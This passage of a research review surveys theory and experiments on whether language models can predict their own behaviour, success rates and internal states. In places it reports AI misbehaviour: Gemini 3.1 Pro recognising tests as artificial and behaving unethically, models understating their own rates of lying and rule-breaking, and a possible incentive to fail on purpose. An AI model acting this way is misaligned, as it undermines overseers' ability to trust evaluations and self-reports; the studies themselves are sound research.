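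Even at 0.28, the runner could leave the probability of training at 0.25 and come to believe that training guarantees victory, since 0.25 × 1 + 0.75 × 0.04 is also 0.28. The beliefs would again be consistent, but the runner would train no more than before. Consistency alone therefore doesn't determine whether a raised hope changes the runner's behaviour or only the runner's view of the facts.

Ngo proposes replacing fixed goals with "drives", weak forces that pull certain beliefs upwards. Evidence limits their effect on factual beliefs. The runner has evidence about how much training helps, so that belief hardly moves. But any belief about whether the runner will train can make itself true, so no evidence holds it back, and even a weak drive can pull it close to 1.

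Suppose evidence acts like a spring, pulling a belief back more strongly the further it moves. If the drive can stretch the spring by only 0.01, the runner ends up certain to train and believes the chance of winning is then 0.37 instead of 0.36. With a weaker drive, the error is smaller but the runner still ends up certain to train. Ngo suggests defining a fully rational agent as the limit in which its drives become arbitrarily weak compared with the evidence.

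Ngo treats the drives as part of a broader picture in which an agent is a web of beliefs. Neighbouring beliefs usually agree, but the web as a whole may contain contradictions. He takes this picture partly from logical induction, where each trader enforces consistency among a few statements. He also uses the picture to explain procrastination. People may believe that training is the best choice and still not train, because they don't believe they are the sort of person who acts on such judgements.

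Ngo regards the theory as informal and unfinished. One open problem is that weak drives may leave an agent stuck with a poor set of consistent beliefs. Suppose the delivery robot with the wheels described earlier starts with a belief of 0.4 that it will take the short corridor. It then takes that corridor only about 35% of the time, so the evidence lowers the belief. A very weak drive can't reverse this, and the robot settles on the long corridor. FixDT would choose the short corridor directly, but it first has to find and compare all the consistent beliefs. Ngo tentatively suggests that an agent might explore a hypothetical set of beliefs without interference from its current ones, then gradually move towards it.

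## Language models asked to predict their own behaviour

Most of the agents in the theories so far are idealised ones that no computer could run. With language models, however, researchers can run a direct test: they ask a model what it would do in a situation, then put it in that situation and compare its behaviour with its prediction. If agents find it harder to model themselves than their environment, such tests might show it.

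### What a fair test needs

A language model's correct prediction of its own behaviour is weak evidence that it has a self-model. Suppose a model continues number sequences with an even number 80% of the time. Anyone who always guesses "even" will be right 80% of the time without knowing anything else about the model, so the model's self-predictions have to be more accurate than that.

Even a better score may reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave. Assistants learn from similar text and behave in similar ways, so a model with this knowledge can predict itself and other assistants fairly well. Researchers therefore train a second model on the same record of the first model's behaviour and have both predict what the first will do in new situations. If the first model still does better, that suggests it has "privileged access", meaning information about itself that an outsider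 can't get from the record. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) compares this with hunger, which people can notice without watching their own behaviour.

In the same paper, a language model's apparent ability to report its own temperature, the setting that controls how random its word choices are, failed this kind of comparison. The model reported its temperature after writing a sentence, but another model that read the same prompt and sentence could infer the temperature equally well. When told to write a "crazy" sentence, the first model generally reported a high temperature whatever the setting was.

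### Predicting a short answer

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) tested how well language models could predict their own behaviour. They took a prompt, such as the beginning of a sentence to complete, and asked the model for a property of the answer it would give, such as its second character. The model had to reply without writing out any reasoning. They trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour, then tested it on kinds of prompt not included in the training.

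Before training, the models did about as well as someone who always guessed the most common answer. Training raised GPT-4o's accuracy from 32.6% to 49.4%. Binder and colleagues also trained each model on the other's record, with these results:

| Predictor | Accuracy on Llama 70B | Accuracy on GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 70B | 48.5% | 36.6% |
| GPT-4o | 31.8% | 49.4% |

Each model predicted itself better than the other model could, and better than it could predict the other model, so the gap can't come merely from one model being more capable or more predictable. Accuracy averaged 49% for self-prediction and 34% for cross-prediction. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at 35.2% after 10,000 examples. But for the older GPT-3.5, the advantage of self-prediction was only 0.8 percentage points.

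The predictions also partly adjusted when the model's behaviour changed. Binder and colleagues trained GPT-4o further on 1,000 answers from a different model, without any new examples of self-prediction. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

Binder and colleagues suggest that the models simulate themselves. A language model passes its input through a fixed series of layers to produce each word or part of a word. If it is asked to predict the second character of its answer to a prompt, some layers might work out the answer and later ones pick out the character. This wouldn't lead to a regress, because the model would be simulating an ordinary answer rather than another self-prediction. The calculation also has to end because the number of layers is fixed.

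Self-simulation would also explain some of the failures. The models could not beat the simple baseline when predicting the sentiment of a film review they would write, the name of a story's main character or the length of their response. Writing a review takes many passes through the model's layers, but the model had to predict the result in one, so a shortage of computation explains the failure without any paradox.

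The advantage also disappeared on a question about social pressure. Llama predicted whether it would change an answer after a follow-up such as "Are you sure?" with 74.5% accuracy, where guessing would have scored 50%. GPT-4o, trained on records of Llama's behaviour, predicted what Llama would do with 76.5% accuracy.

### The problem of similar models

Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025) raised another objection in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. A model may predict itself best because no other model is as similar to it, even if it has no special access to itself. A fair test would compare its predictions with those of an almost identical model.

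Song and colleagues tested 21 open models, including some that differed only in the random numbers from which their training started. They gave each model pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, measured which sentence the model assigned a higher probability, and then asked it which was better English. If a model has privileged access to its own probabilities, its answers should match them more closely than they match those of a nearly identical model.

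They found that the more similar two models were, the better one's judgements matched the other's probabilities, but a model had no further advantage when the probabilities were its own. Agreement was low, at about 0.25 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

This result doesn't directly contradict the earlier one. Song and colleagues didn't train their models in self-prediction, and the models in *Looking Inward* also did poorly before such training. But no model in *Looking Inward* predicted the behaviour of a nearly identical one, so similarity may explain part of the advantage that models had in predicting themselves.

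### Tests on newer models

*Would this change your answer?* (Karvonen, Ong and colleagues, 2026) repeated the comparison with more varied questions. In one example, the model Gemma 3 misdescribed the range of a short random-number function in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 after the researchers renamed the function's inputs from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b". A model that understands its own behaviour should be able to predict the effect of such a change.

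Karvonen and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B on 23,944 examples each, once to predict their own behaviour and once to predict the other's. Each model predicted the other as well as the other predicted itself. Belinda Li and colleagues had found a self-prediction advantage with the same two models on the narrower task of predicting whether removing a planted hint would change an answer. According to *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026), Li and colleagues also found that models need less data to learn to explain themselves than to explain another model. Karvonen and colleagues are unsure why the results differ. The advantage may be fragile, or it may appear only after a model has learned the general pattern of its behaviour, which takes longer on a broad range of questions.

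In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) tested models that had no special training. Across four tasks, such as predicting a particular word in their next response, the models generally predicted themselves better than other models did (p = 0.021). However, the other models had not learned from a record of the behaviour they were predicting, so the result doesn't establish privileged access.

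Naphade and colleagues' experiment with GPT-5.2 is more relevant to planning. The model chose between two options in an ethical dilemma. They recorded its choices after long reasoning, its immediate choices, and its immediate predictions of what it would choose after reasoning. The predictions matched the reasoned choices more closely than the immediate choices did. GPT-5.2 could therefore partly anticipate where its reasoning would lead without writing it out, as a coarse self-model should. But it may only have known how careful reasoning about such dilemmas usually ends, which another model could also know.

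*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026), the broadest test, gave less favourable results. It used nine evaluations of behaviours, including giving in to pressure, lying and breaking rules while using tools, on models including Claude Sonnet 5, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro. Each model estimated how often it would show a behaviour under various conditions. Blandfort and Pawar then calculated the correlation between its estimates and the measured rates, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one.

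When models predicted their own behaviour from only a description of the situation, their predictions correlated with their actual behaviour at 0.04. Showing them the exact test questions raised the correlation to 0.24, but it was 0.28 when they answered the same questions about "capable AI agents in general". The average of other models' answers about themselves correlated with the target model's behaviour at 0.35, and the average of those other models' measured behaviour, which requires no predictions, correlated with it at 0.53. The frontier models were not detectably better at describing themselves than the smaller ones.

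A null result like this means little if all models behave alike, because a model then has nothing distinctive to know about itself. Blandfort and Pawar estimate that the share of reliably measurable variation that is specific to one model ranges from about 4% on tests of capability to 97% on some tests of rule-breaking by agents. The lack of an advantage is therefore most informative on those rule-breaking tests. On two of them, models' predictions correlated more strongly with their behaviour, by about 0.2, when they were asked about themselves rather than about agents in general. But other models' answers about themselves predicted that behaviour at least about as well.

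The one clear effect of naming the model as the subject was to lower its estimates of harmful behaviour by about 15 percentage points, compared with its estimates for a generic agent. Llama 3.3, for example, predicted that it would never abandon a correct answer under pressure, on any topic.

Blandfort and Pawar also gave the models a record of measured behaviour to learn from. Models given their own record predicted their own behaviour no better than they predicted another model's behaviour when given that model's record. This is the study's closest approach to a direct comparison of the two tasks, and it suggests that, for current models, predicting themselves is about as hard as predicting another assistant.

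A smaller study, *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?* (2026), found a similar result when it tested whether two models could predict which considerations their own forecasts would depend on. On average, the model that made the forecast was only about one point more accurate than one that had not. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the overall evidence on privileged access as mixed.

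### Training that changes the model it describes

Training a language model to predict itself can change its behaviour, because the same network makes the predictions and produces the behaviour. Blandfort and Pawar found that after such training, a model's predictions partly described how it had behaved before the training. Retraining the model on its updated behaviour could change that behaviour again, much as some forecasts change the outcomes they predict.

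Binder and colleagues allowed for the change in behaviour caused by self-prediction training by recording Llama's behaviour after that training and using the record to train GPT-4o. In one version of their experiment, Karvonen and colleagues tried to prevent the change by penalising Qwen3-8B during training whenever its responses in ordinary conversation moved away from the original model's. Its behaviour stayed almost the same, but its self-predictions didn't improve. Training a model to predict itself can therefore change the behaviour it is predicting, but this can be avoided, and it wasn't what limited accuracy in that experiment.

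### Noticing a change in internal activity

In 2025 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic tested whether Claude models could notice something about their present internal state. He added a pattern representing a concept to a model's activations, the numbers that pass between its layers, and asked the model whether it detected anything unusual. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) reports that the models detected the change with more than trivial accuracy. It also says that the test requires privileged access by design, because the added pattern appears nowhere in the text.

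Singh and colleagues dispute what the models detected. They added trials that pushed the model towards a concept through the prompt, without altering its activations. Four open models often reported tampering in these trials, even when instructed to distinguish it from the effects of the prompt. The models may therefore have noticed only that something was unusual. *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic* (2026) similarly argues that models can detect a disturbance without identifying the concept behind it. Singh and colleagues couldn't run their test on the Claude models that Lindsey used, which may behave differently.

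We can't infer much about self-prediction from either result. A model could detect a disturbance but be unable to predict what it will do next, or it could predict its next answer by simulation without representing its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026), which presents Lindsey's work, also distinguishes introspection from the self-modelling that *Looking Inward* tested.

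### Forecasting success

A model can also estimate its chance of completing a task. This differs from predicting a short answer because success depends on the task as well as on the model.

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models to estimate how likely they were to succeed at each of 1,140 short programming tasks before attempting it. The researchers switched off hidden reasoning because a model could otherwise solve the task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, although most gave somewhat higher estimates for the tasks they could do.

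Each model then received a series of nine contracts that paid $1 for success and cost $1 for failure, with tasks chosen so that it could complete half of them. The model could see its earlier attempts and results, but it still predicted success more than half the time. Some models learned to be cautious. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came to accept only about half of the contracts and made a profit, while GPT-4.1 remained confident and roughly broke even. The models' decisions were approximately rational given their estimates of success, so the problem was mainly in the estimates.

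Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied longer tasks, in which an agent had to change several files of a software project. One copy of a model did the work, and another estimated its chance of success. The average estimates for 100 tasks were:

| Model | True success rate | 25% of the way | Halfway | 75% of the way | After seeing the finished work |
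|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% |

Confidence fell during the work, but it fell about as much on successful attempts as on failed ones. It was high again when the forecaster reviewed the finished work. Barkan and colleagues had found instead that the Claude Sonnet models grew more confident as they progressed through another set of long programming tasks. Watching the work did not reliably help a model recognise failure in either study.

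One task required a setting from the Chromium browser. Before the work began, the forecaster gave a 45% chance of success and identified the main risk as not knowing the setting's exact name. After seeing a plausible solution, it raised its estimate to 82%, but the solution failed. This is somewhat like self-delusion, because the forecaster treated the guess in the solution as evidence that the guess was correct. But the missing fact was about Chromium rather than the model, so a poor forecast of success is not necessarily a failure of self-modelling.

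### Missing records rather than a regress

None of these forecasts had to refer to itself. In the experiments of Kaddour and colleagues, the forecaster was separate from the agent doing the work and didn't influence it. A correct forecast could exist and every calculation ended, so the errors must have a cause other than self-reference or endless calculation.

The models mispredict their own behaviour partly because they lack a record of their results. Kaddour and colleagues fitted a curve that replaced each of GPT-5.2-Codex's confidence estimates with the success rate usually observed at that estimate. This reduced the average gap between confidence and success from 42 percentage points to 1. The model had misjudged its overall ability, an error that a record of past attempts can correct.

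Such a correction doesn't help the model predict which attempts will succeed. Giving every task a 35% chance of success would be perfectly calibrated for GPT-5.2-Codex but useless for choosing between tasks. After seeing the work, GPT-5.2-Codex gives a randomly chosen successful attempt a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failed one about 58% of the time, counting ties as half, compared with 50% for guessing. Rescaling the estimates doesn't improve this figure because it leaves their order unchanged.

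*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) describes an attempt to train this ability. At every step, an agent in simulated household tasks stated its confidence that the attempt would succeed, and training rewarded it for accuracy once the result was known. Its calibration error fell from 0.42 to below 0.12. The trained agent could identify from the first step which tasks it was likely to fail. It was less able to distinguish a successful attempt from a failed one at the same task. That difference depends on choices the agent has yet to make and on how the environment responds.

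Like other forecasters rewarded for accuracy, the agent could have an incentive to make its predictions come true, in this case by failing on purpose. Task success didn't fall in this experiment, so there was no sign that the agent had learned to do this.

In Karvonen and colleagues' study, training also corrected a crude error by Qwen3-8B. Before training, the model always answered that it would change its view if the user's stated opinion were removed from the prompt. After training on other kinds of question, it identified 82% of the cases in which its view would change, with a false-alarm rate of only 9%. The much larger Qwen3.5-397B began with the opposite error, always answering that its view would stay the same, and after training it identified only 11% of the real changes. The smaller model failed largely because it lacked suitable examples, but examples alone didn't solve the problem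 for the larger one.

### Predicting the effects of actions

An agent that plans also needs to know what its actions will do. *Can LLMs predict the outcomes of machine learning experiments?* (2026) had five frontier models propose changes to small machine learning programs and predict how much each change would improve or worsen a score. All five underestimated large effects. They were no more optimistic about their own proposals than about other models' proposals, with an average difference of 0.01 standard deviations.

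These predictions take the action as given, so they test a world model more than a self-model. It made little difference which model carried out the proposal. The experiment also covered only single changes. Over a long task, an agent also has to predict its later choices, because each choice depends on the results of earlier ones.

The evidence is thinnest for long tasks. The studies of long programming tasks asked models only for the chance of success, not for the sequence of actions or their effects. In Blandfort and Pawar's tests of agents, the models saw only the opening situation, so their errors may reflect the difficulty of predicting a long interaction as much as poor self-knowledge. A more direct test would give two models the same record of one model's long tasks, then compare their predictions of its later actions and the effects of those actions. Models' success at predicting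 the second character of their own responses doesn't show that they could predict their behaviour over long tasks, since self-prediction failed even for responses as long as a film review.

### Whether training favours self-models

*A case for LLMs as Self-predictors*, a 2026 essay, argues that language models will tend to develop self-models because they have to deal with people. Its example is a chess player who leaves a piece undefended and sees that the opponent hasn't noticed. The player makes the next move quickly, because a long pause might alert the opponent. To decide how fast to move, the player has to consider how the opponent will interpret the player's behaviour.

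According to the essay, language models face similar pressure. Developers train them to give responses that people approve of, so it helps a model to predict what users want and expect from it. A model that also acts in the world, for example by using software tools, should learn to predict its own actions. The essay treats actions as beliefs that make themselves more likely to come true, much as fixed-point decision theory does, and goals as likely outcomes that depend on the agent's actions.

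The main evidence comes from Google DeepMind's tests of Gemini 3.1 Pro, which often recognised a scenario as artificial and behaved unethically anyway. It did this more often when it treated the scenario as a puzzle or simulation than when it suspected a trap. Even when it believed it was being evaluated, it behaved unethically about a quarter of the time. The essay attributes this to Gemini producing the behaviour that best fitted the scenario rather than pursuing a stable goal.

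These results show that Gemini's interpretation of a situation affects its behaviour, but nobody compared its predictions with its actions, so we can't tell whether it predicted what it would do. A system with no self-model could behave the same way if it had learned from its training text how AI systems act in such stories.

The social argument gives a plausible reason for some kind of self-model to form, but not necessarily an accurate one. Most users expect a model to behave like a typical AI assistant, so it may need only a general picture of assistants to meet their expectations. Blandfort and Pawar found such a picture when they asked models about themselves. The essay also acknowledges that some primates live in large groups without having developed human-like intelligence, so social pressure may not be enough on its own.

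A model would be under more pressure to learn how it differs from other assistants if it often dealt with people or AI systems that had studied that particular model, because these opponents would know the differences. The essay reports no experiment testing this, but researchers could train models in repeated games against such opponents and check whether the models became better at predicting themselves than an outsider with the same record.
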